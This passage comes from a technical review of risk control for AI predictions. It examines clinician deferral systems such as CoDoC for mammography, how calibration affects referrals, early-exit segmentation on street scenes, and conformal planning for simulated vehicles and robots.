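Much of that improvement arises because Bedi and colleagues counted an omission as found if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The flags alone covered 56.7% of omissions. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). Clinicians also edited hallucinated sentences at similar rates with and without a flag. So risk control kept the number of unflagged errors low, but the experiment didn't show that the final summaries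 were better.

CARE's scores are not probabilities either. An average of 0.6 means the second model's ratings were mixed, and neither of CARE's losses depends on whether 60% of such sentences are true.

### Letting confidence decide who reads a scan

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoDoC, a program that decides whether an AI system or a clinician should diagnose a scan. Earlier methods searched for a range of confidence scores in which to defer to the clinician. Dvijotham and colleagues object that many ranges may do equally well on a small sample, which leaves no good way to choose among them.

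CoDoC instead estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians each are at different AI scores, and smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. For example, if the AI is right on 70% of scans with scores near 0.4 and clinicians are right on 85%, CoDoC sends these scans to clinicians. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that CoDoC typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to clinicians in between. CoDoC never uses the images, and to learn when to defer it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case.

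The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
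| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first radiologist, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Deferring to two radiologists also saved 1.4 readings per examination. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 21%.

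Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on US mammograms with another developer's AI. CoDoC and the radiologists both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, and the AI alone had 86.7%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so these figures correspond to 29 and 26 detected cancers. The gain in specificity, from 84.5% for the radiologists to 90.9% for CoDoC, is more convincing because it was measured on thousands of examinations.

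In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested on chest X-rays. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have achieved a significant improvement. Deferral helps only if the score separates the scans the AI gets wrong from those it gets right.

CoDoC picks the rule with the best estimated balance of sensitivity and specificity on past cases, but it offers no guarantee like those of risk control. In the English test, it learned the rule from 12,169 examinations with 243 cancers, and Dvijotham and colleagues used further cases to choose the amount of smoothing.

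In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), the Dutch researchers Verboom, Kroes and colleagues later tested a related strategy for mammograms. They used an AI model that outputs a probability of malignancy and a measure of its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the model's output alone determines whether the woman is recalled for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, the data covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The data included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that appeared between screening rounds.

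*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports cancer detection and recall for its hybrid reading strategy comparable to those of double reading. Radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations. One version of the strategy measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. Healthcare in Europe shows the only screen-detected cancer that this version would have missed, in a 52-year-old woman.

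The same idea works outside cancer screening. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that draws on CoDoC to stage liver fibrosis, or scarring. The model was better than radiologists at recognising early fibrosis but worse at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 74–92%.

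### Same labels, different referrals

For two outcomes, entropy depends only on the probability. It is 0.10 when the probability of malignancy is 0.02 and 0.61 when it rises to 0.30. Distorting the probabilities therefore changes who reads a scan, even if every label stays the same.

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 patients, a model labels a patient "diseased" if the probability of disease is above 0.50, and a radiologist reads every scan with a confidence score below 0.95. An overconfident version of the model doubles each patient's log-odds, and an underconfident version halves them.

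| Patients | Of whom diseased | Calibrated probability | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.125 |
| 250 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| **Scans referred** | | **400** | **150** | **1,000** |
| **Diseased patients not referred** | | **12** | **37** | **0** |

All three versions give the same labels, 92.3% of them correct. But the overconfident version cuts referrals from 400 to 150 and triples the number of diseased patients whom no radiologist checks. The underconfident version sends every scan to a radiologist, so it saves no work.

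Suppose the calibrated probabilities come from a full model and the distorted ones from an early exit. The gap in 0-1 loss is zero, so label control would accept either distortion. The Brier gap is 0.0105 for the overconfident distortion and 0.028 for the underconfident one. Given enough calibration data, Brier control would reject both at a level of 0.01, but it could accept both at 0.05. A hospital that uses Brier control to protect referrals therefore needs a strict level.

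A hospital could also fix the problem by choosing new referral limits. All three versions rank the patients in the same order, so referring scans with an overconfident probability between 0.005 and 0.95 would give the original 400 referrals. CoDoC and the methods of Sesia and Svetnik can likewise work with poor probabilities because they fit the decision rule to the scores as they are.

This remedy can fail in an early-exit network, which may distort the probabilities for some patients but not others. Suppose an overconfident early exit estimates one patient's 10% risk as 1.2%, while the full model correctly estimates another patient's risk as 2%. The first patient now appears safer than the second, so any single limit low enough to refer her would also refer the other. The hospital would need a separate limit for each exit, or probabilities that correspond to the same risk at every exit.

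### Clinicians who see the probabilities

New referral limits also do not help a doctor who reads the model's probabilities directly. *Deep-learning tool for early identification of non-traumatic intracranial hemorrhage etiology* had clinicians diagnose the cause of brain haemorrhages from CT scans and clinical information, with and without a model's probabilities for the possible causes. Their average accuracy was 72.5% without the probabilities and 80.3% with them.

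The effect varied by cause. With the probabilities, the share of aneurysms that the clinicians recognised rose from 87.4% to 96.4%, and the share of haemorrhages due to high blood pressure rose from 79.8% to 93.1%. But for cavernous malformations, which are clusters of abnormal blood vessels, the share fell from 65.5% to 46.4%.

The published p-value for that fall is 0.971, which more likely reflects a one-sided test for improvement than the absence of an effect. If so, the same test for harm would give about 0.03. The probabilities may therefore have helped with most cases but led clinicians away from one of the less obvious diagnoses.

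The experiment compared seeing the probabilities with not seeing them, so it can't show whether calibrated values help more than distorted ones. Testing that would require showing different clinicians calibrated, overconfident and underconfident values for the same scans, with identical labels.

Such a test might find that doctors make more errors when a model's displayed confidence is too high or too low. Suppose a doctor knows that she is right on 80% of a certain kind of scan, and she adopts the model's label whenever its displayed confidence is higher than that. If the model is right on 70% of these scans and displays 0.70, she keeps her own diagnoses and her accuracy stays at 80%. If it displays 0.95, she adopts its labels and her accuracy falls to 70%. If the model is instead right on 90% of the scans but displays 0.75, her accuracy stays at 80%, although following the model would have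 raised it to 90%.

Real clinicians may pay either more or less attention to such numbers. CARE's flags had no clear effect on whether clinicians edited a hallucinated sentence, so a better-calibrated number may not change what they do.

### What past records cannot show

Most of these results come from records of past cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the CoDoC research "purely theoretical" and say that it did not take place in real clinical settings. The radiologists in the English data read mammograms as part of their normal work, without CoDoC. With CoDoC, they would see only the examinations for which the AI's prediction was uncertain. They might read these more carefully because they expect problems, or less accurately because the easy cases no longer give them a rest, but the records contain no examples of either effect.

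Past decisions also affect which diagnoses count as true. In the US data with about 30 cancers in the test set, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy within 120 days confirmed it, and about 97% of the examinations led to no biopsy. A cancer that the radiologist missed would therefore usually count as no cancer, and an AI that detected it would be scored as raising a false alarm. This probably explains part of the radiologists' 96.7% sensitivity. In the English data, with 39 months of follow-up, even two radiologists with arbitration caught only 67.6% of cancers.

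Reading fewer examinations also doesn't save a proportional amount of time, because the cases left for radiologists are likely to be harder. RSNA News' *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports Verboom's view that measuring the time saved will need further research, ideally a prospective trial. As a rough estimate from the German reading times, radiologists would save about 25% of their time if the 38% of examinations that the AI handles would have taken 16 seconds each and the rest take 30. Verboom expects that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist looking at their mammogram, but RSNA quotes her as saying, "We're not there yet."

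When tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC with two radiologists would have caught about 14 more of the 414 cancers in the English data than double reading did. But the records can't show whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed these women's treatment or lengthened their lives.

The lung-cancer study has a similar limit. Its patients received whatever treatment their doctors chose at the time, so an event rate of 10% among the selected patients describes their risk under that treatment. A trial would treat the selected patients less intensively, which might raise their event rate. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but they contain too few comparable patients who received the gentler treatment to show whether the rate would rise. Only a trial that randomly assigns similar patients to the two treatments can show whether selecting patients this way is safe.

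## Studies with driving data and simulated vehicles

Driving researchers can use simulated cars to run dangerous tests that would be unethical with patients. The most direct test of risk control of predictive distributions on driving data uses street photographs. Other studies apply risk control later, when a planner sets the car's distance from people and obstacles.

### Street scenes from Cityscapes

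Cityscapes is a collection of street photographs in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or person. Jazbec and colleagues used a network with four exits that gives each pixel a predictive distribution. The maximum saving is 75%, for an image that leaves at the first exit. They chose the threshold on 400 images, tested it on 100 others and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

For labels, the loss was based on the overlap between predicted and true areas, as in one of the polyp experiments, but was usually averaged over all classes. For distributions, it was the Brier loss averaged over the pixels. The network's confidence in an image was the largest class probability at each pixel, averaged over the image. The table shows the percentage savings under high-probability control.

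| What the loss compares | Level 0.01 | Level 0.05 | Level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with true labels | 6.3 | 33.7 | 53.5 |
| Distribution with true labels | 0 | 13.6 | 43.4 |
| Labels with the full model's labels | 6.3 | 39.2 | 61.8 |
| Distribution with the full model's labels | 0 | 39.3 | 58.4 |

As on ImageNet, protecting the distribution usually saves less. The zeros at 0.01 again come from a calibration set that is too small. With 400 images, the confidence bound can't fall below about 0.012, and passing at 0.01 would take at least 462 images.

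With true labels and a level of 0.05, the network stops on average at exit 2.7 under label control and at exit 3.5 under distribution control. These results are only loosely comparable, because a 0.05 drop in overlap and a 0.05 rise in Brier loss do different amounts of harm. When the full model supplies the labels, the label loss is a share of pixels, which is more comparable to the pixel-averaged Brier loss. The two savings at 0.05 are then almost identical.

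The two distribution rows differ much more, with savings at the 0.05 level of 13.6% for the performance gap test and 39.3% for the consistency test. The network and confidence score are the same, so the larger saving must come from a lower threshold. A threshold that passes the consistency test would often fail the performance gap test at the same level. The early exits probably err in the same direction as the full model, but further, as in the example where the early exit gave 0.90, the full model gave 0.80 and the truth was 0.70. An engineer who has no labelled street scenes, and so relies on the consistency test, could easily let this network stop too soon.

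In a car, the savings may matter more for energy use than for reaction time. If the full network takes 100 milliseconds per image, a saving of 43% would shorten the average by 43 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 metres. But the hardest images still go through all four exits, so the car's designers would have to allow for the full 100 milliseconds.

### From pixel confidence to image confidence

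The network has a confidence score for every pixel but must decide when to stop for the whole image. Jazbec and colleagues tried three pixel scores (the largest probability, the margin and the entropy) and combined them in three ways:

- The mean is the average over all pixels.
- The quantile is the score that a quarter of the pixels fall below.
- The patch score is the lowest average in any small window, for example one of 50 × 50 pixels.

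In the earlier example, a distant child covers 2,000 of an image's 2.1 million pixels. If the network has a confidence of 0.30 on the child and 0.98 everywhere else, the mean is 0.979 and the quantile is 0.98, so the image looks easy by both measures. A window that contains the whole child averages about 0.44. With most thresholds, this is low enough to keep the network running.

The patch score therefore seems the natural choice for a car. It also saved slightly more at strict levels in the experiment. With true labels and a level of 0.05, distribution control saved 18–19% with patch scores and 14–18% with the mean or the quantile, but at 0.1 the differences were small. No way of combining the scores helps if the network is confidently wrong, for instance if it assigns the child's pixels a 0.98 probability of being "road".

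### A child among two million pixels

The Brier loss should reveal such a mistake, but even the worst possible loss on the child adds only 0.002 to the pixel average. A level of 0.05 would allow 26 missed children of that size in every image. The early exit could also offset one missed child with a loss 0.002 lower on the road, buildings and sky.

The label loss is much more sensitive here. Suppose the image contains ten classes, the child is the only person in it, and the full model's overlap for "person" is 0.8. If the early exit misses the child, the average overlap falls by 0.08, about 40 times as much as the Brier average rises. So in this experiment, controlling the label loss may protect pedestrians better than controlling the Brier loss. The difference arises because the Brier loss is averaged over pixels, and an engineer could change that averaging without giving up the Brier loss.

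| Weighting | Child's share of the total weight | Brier gap if the early exit misses the child |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels equal | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Only a region of 200,000 pixels in the car's path | 1% | 0.02 |
| "Person" pixels count 100 times | 9% | 0.17 |
| Ten classes equal | 10% | 0.20 |

The gap stays between −2 and 2 in every row, so the usual confidence bounds still apply. The last two rows would make the missed child count against a level of 0.05, but their weights depend on the true class, so the loss is no longer strictly proper. If a pixel has a 2% chance of showing a person and "person" has 100 times the weight of other classes, stating a probability of about 67% gives the lowest expected loss. Tuning with this loss would favour exits that exaggerate the chance of a pedestrian, and a car that used their probabilities directly would brake far too often.

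Weights based only on position avoid this problem because they are fixed before anyone knows what the pixel shows. But the region in the table is still too large, since a gap of 0.02 passes at the 0.05 level. The engineer could use a smaller region, set a stricter level, or control two risks at once, with one limit on the ordinary Brier average and another on missed pedestrians.

### Scenes from a video game

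Jazbec and colleagues repeated the experiment with images from the video game GTA5, using 800 for calibration and 200 for testing. They used the weak network from the discussion of relative risk, which they had trained further on about 12,000 game images.

With true labels and a level of 0.05, label control sent every image out at the first exit, for the maximum saving of 75%, while distribution control saved only 4%. When the full model supplied the labels, label control saved only 21%, so the exits must often disagree about the labels of individual pixels. The gap between 75% and 4% is therefore not strong evidence that the first exit has good labels and bad probabilities. The average overlap barely changed, perhaps because it was low at every exit.

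The patch score appears to do far better on these images, with a saving of 18% under distribution control instead of 4%, but the 18% figure is doubtful. For patch scores, the published table gives identical savings for the performance gap risk and the consistency risk at all three levels and with all three pixel scores. This is probably a copying error, because the other ways of combining scores give very different values for the two risks.

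### Planning for the worst errors

A planner turns a perceived scene into steering and braking. Many planners use model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best path over the next second or so and carries out only the first step. Safe planning requires an estimate of how far the planner's predictions may be wrong, and the average error is a poor guide. If nine position errors are 0.3 metres and the tenth is 2 metres, the average is 0.47 metres, and a safety margin of that size would not prevent a collision in the tenth case.

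In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) limit a spectral risk instead, which is a weighted average of the possible outcomes in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. Their main example, conditional value-at-risk, is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, which is 2 metres for the ten errors above.

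The planner's safety buffer comes from calibration data:

1. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual position of an obstacle in 1,000 examples.
2. Weight each distance by its rank, which for this risk means counting only the worst 100 or so.
3. Add an imaginary example with the worst possible loss, as in conformal risk control.
4. Choose the smallest buffer that is at least as large as the resulting weighted average.

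The planner then stays at least that much further from the predicted obstacle. In the imaginary example, with a maximum loss of 5, the buffer grows by only about 5 centimetres.

The first simulation had two stationary obstacles. Eom and Ersal gave the planner position estimates that were off by about a metre in each of two directions, and calibration produced a 2.25-metre buffer. In the second simulation, an obstacle approached in a straight line at constant speed, and they added a half-metre error in each direction to its predicted position. The competing planner estimated risk from 100 samples of the same faulty predictions. The table covers 1,000 runs with the moving obstacle.

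| | Competing planner | Calibrated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit at least once | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average time to compute a path | 105 ms | 50 ms |

The planner was supposed to compute a new path every 100 milliseconds, so the less safe competitor was also slightly too slow. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible obstacle paths, so the 6% of runs that broke the limit don't contradict it.

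However, the comparison rather favours the new method, which had 1,000 examples of how wrong the predictions were, while the competitor had none. With the same examples, an engineer could have measured the constant error and subtracted it. By a rough calculation, that would have cut the buffer for the stationary obstacles from 2.25 metres to about 1.1. The experiment shows that calibration data are valuable, but not that the new method is the best way to use them.

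The weights depend on the true distribution of the losses, which is unknown, so Eom and Ersal estimate it from 100 separate examples. The risk stayed within the limit in their tests, and using 1,000 examples made no meaningful difference, but the proof of the guarantee does not cover the estimate.

One could try to limit the Brier gap on the worst 10% of street scenes in the same way. Even if the proof could be extended to early exits, 400 images would be too few, because only the worst 40 would count and, at a level of 0.05, their average gap would have to be about 0.001 or less.

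### Adjusting behaviour after each decision

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adjusts how cautious the planner is according to how its past decisions turned out, without certifying the predictions. It uses the same update as rolling risk control, but applies it to a setting of the planner instead of a threshold on predictions. A bad prediction about a pedestrian on the far side of a square then has no effect on the adjustment, because the error didn't make any decision worse.

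In one experiment, a simulated robot with car-like steering crossed a busy square among pedestrians recorded in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The planner weighed progress towards the goal against distance from the nearest predicted pedestrian. After each step, the weight on distance rose if the nearest real pedestrian was closer than 2 metres and fell otherwise. The experiment compared this planner with three others. The first never avoided people, the second always put a high weight on avoiding them, and the third drew prediction sets around each pedestrian's future position and adjusted their size after each error.

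| Planner | Time to cross | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never avoids people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Prediction sets, fastest version | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Adjusted by past decisions, small steps | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Adjusted by past decisions, large steps | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

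With large enough steps, the new method was faster than the one using prediction sets and had no collisions. But the last column shows a problem with the guarantee, which covers only the average distance to the nearest person, with a target of 2 metres. Every planner met that target, including the one that never avoided people and hit someone. The new method crossed safely because it adjusted quickly when someone was near, which the theorem doesn't require.

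The theorem has the advantage of not assuming independent data, but it does assume that a sufficiently cautious setting brings the average loss down to the chosen level within some number of steps, K. If the planner starts at that setting and losses lie between 0 and 1, the average loss after t steps exceeds the chosen level by at most K/t. With K = 20 and ten decisions a second, this bound would be 1 after two seconds, which is too loose to guarantee anything, and 0.02 after 100 seconds.

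An early-exit network always has a safe setting, since it can run the full model and have a gap of zero, but a vehicle may not have one. When the prediction sets grew so large that the robot had to stop, pedestrians sometimes walked into it.

### Tighter margins

In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calibrate predictions with margins that can be smaller where motion is more predictable. Their method learns a lower and an upper limit for a safety measure based on the distance to an obstacle, and adjusts both as new errors come in.

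The simulations covered a small ground robot and a drone, each with 100 runs under each of three kinds of random disturbance. A planner that ignored the disturbances finished safely in none of the ground robot's runs and in 40–45% of the drone's. The new method and an older one with equal margins on both sides succeeded in every run.

The new method's advantage was passing closer to the obstacle. With one kind of disturbance, the ground robot's smallest clearance was about 0.3% of the obstacle's radius, compared with 1.6% for the older method. This shortens the path, but on a road it would leave almost no margin for errors the simulation didn't include.

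These guarantees are also averages over time and cover one step ahead, while the planner looks ten steps ahead. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024) acknowledge in an earlier paper, *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, that coverage over the whole planning horizon is not assured. If each of ten steps is safe with 95% probability, all ten together might be safe only half the time.

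### Successive video frames

The Cityscapes guarantee assumes that images are independent draws from one source, but a car's camera records video, in which each frame is nearly the same as the one before. If an engineer calibrates on 20 clips of 20 frames each, and the gaps within a clip have a correlation of 0.9, the average over all 400 frames is only about as precise as one from 22 independent images. A bound that treats the frames as 400 independent examples would be far too tight.

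One remedy is to treat a whole drive as a single example and use the average gap over its frames as the loss. The guarantee then applies to new drives from the same source, however the frames within a drive depend on each other. At a level of 0.05, this requires at least 94 separate drives, even if every gap is zero, and recording one long drive at a higher frame rate doesn't reduce that number.

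Dependence between errors also matters when the system is in use. An error rate of 1% could mean one bad frame in every hundred, which software that tracks objects over time can often compensate for, or, with the same average loss, one bad second in every hundred, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. In Tempe, the software failed to recognise the same woman as a pedestrian for more than five seconds.

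The vehicle's own decisions add another kind of dependence, because braking, for example, changes what the next frames show. Zhou and colleagues cite this as a reason the assumptions of ordinary conformal prediction can fail in a moving robot. The adaptive methods are designed to work without those assumptions, but they guarantee only long-run averages.

### What simulations and recordings can show

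Simulation is good for comparing planners because each can face exactly the same obstacle, and the researcher knows its true position. It also lets an engineer see what would have happened under a different decision. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of their method that chooses the planner's setting in advance from calibration data, but it needs the loss for each possible setting, and a recording contains only the decisions that someone actually made.

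The results depend on the errors the researchers build in. A constant error of half a metre is easy to learn from calibration data. Real errors are likely to be harder to learn, because a camera may locate pedestrians well in daylight but miss them at night or behind a parked van. Eom and Ersal list tests on real hardware as future work, and Zhou and colleagues also report only simulations.

Recorded pedestrians have the opposite limitation, since their movements are real but they can't react to a robot that wasn't there. In a replay, someone who would have walked around a stopped robot walks into it, which makes cautious planners look worse than they are. The replay also leaves out reactions to an approaching car, such as stepping back or panicking and running into its path.

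Jazbec and colleagues chose separate thresholds for Cityscapes and GTA5 and split each dataset at random, so the calibration and test images came from the same source. The results therefore don't show how well a threshold calibrated on the game would work on real streets, or how well one calibrated in some cities would work in others. The experiment also didn't use the network's output to control a vehicle. To find out whether distribution control makes driving safer, one could connect the same planner to networks tuned with each loss and count instances of late braking and unnecessary stops.

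Serious crashes are rare, so showing that their rate is low enough takes many trials. The 1,000 runs without a collision in the moving-obstacle simulation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 3 in 1,000. Even if all of Uber's roughly 50,000 trips along the Tempe route had ended without a serious crash, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000. Showing that a car hits a pedestrian less than once in a million encounters takes about three million encounters without a collision. A simulator can produce that many overnight, but the resulting rate applies to real roads only if the simulated pedestrians, weather and sensor errors occur about as often as real ones.
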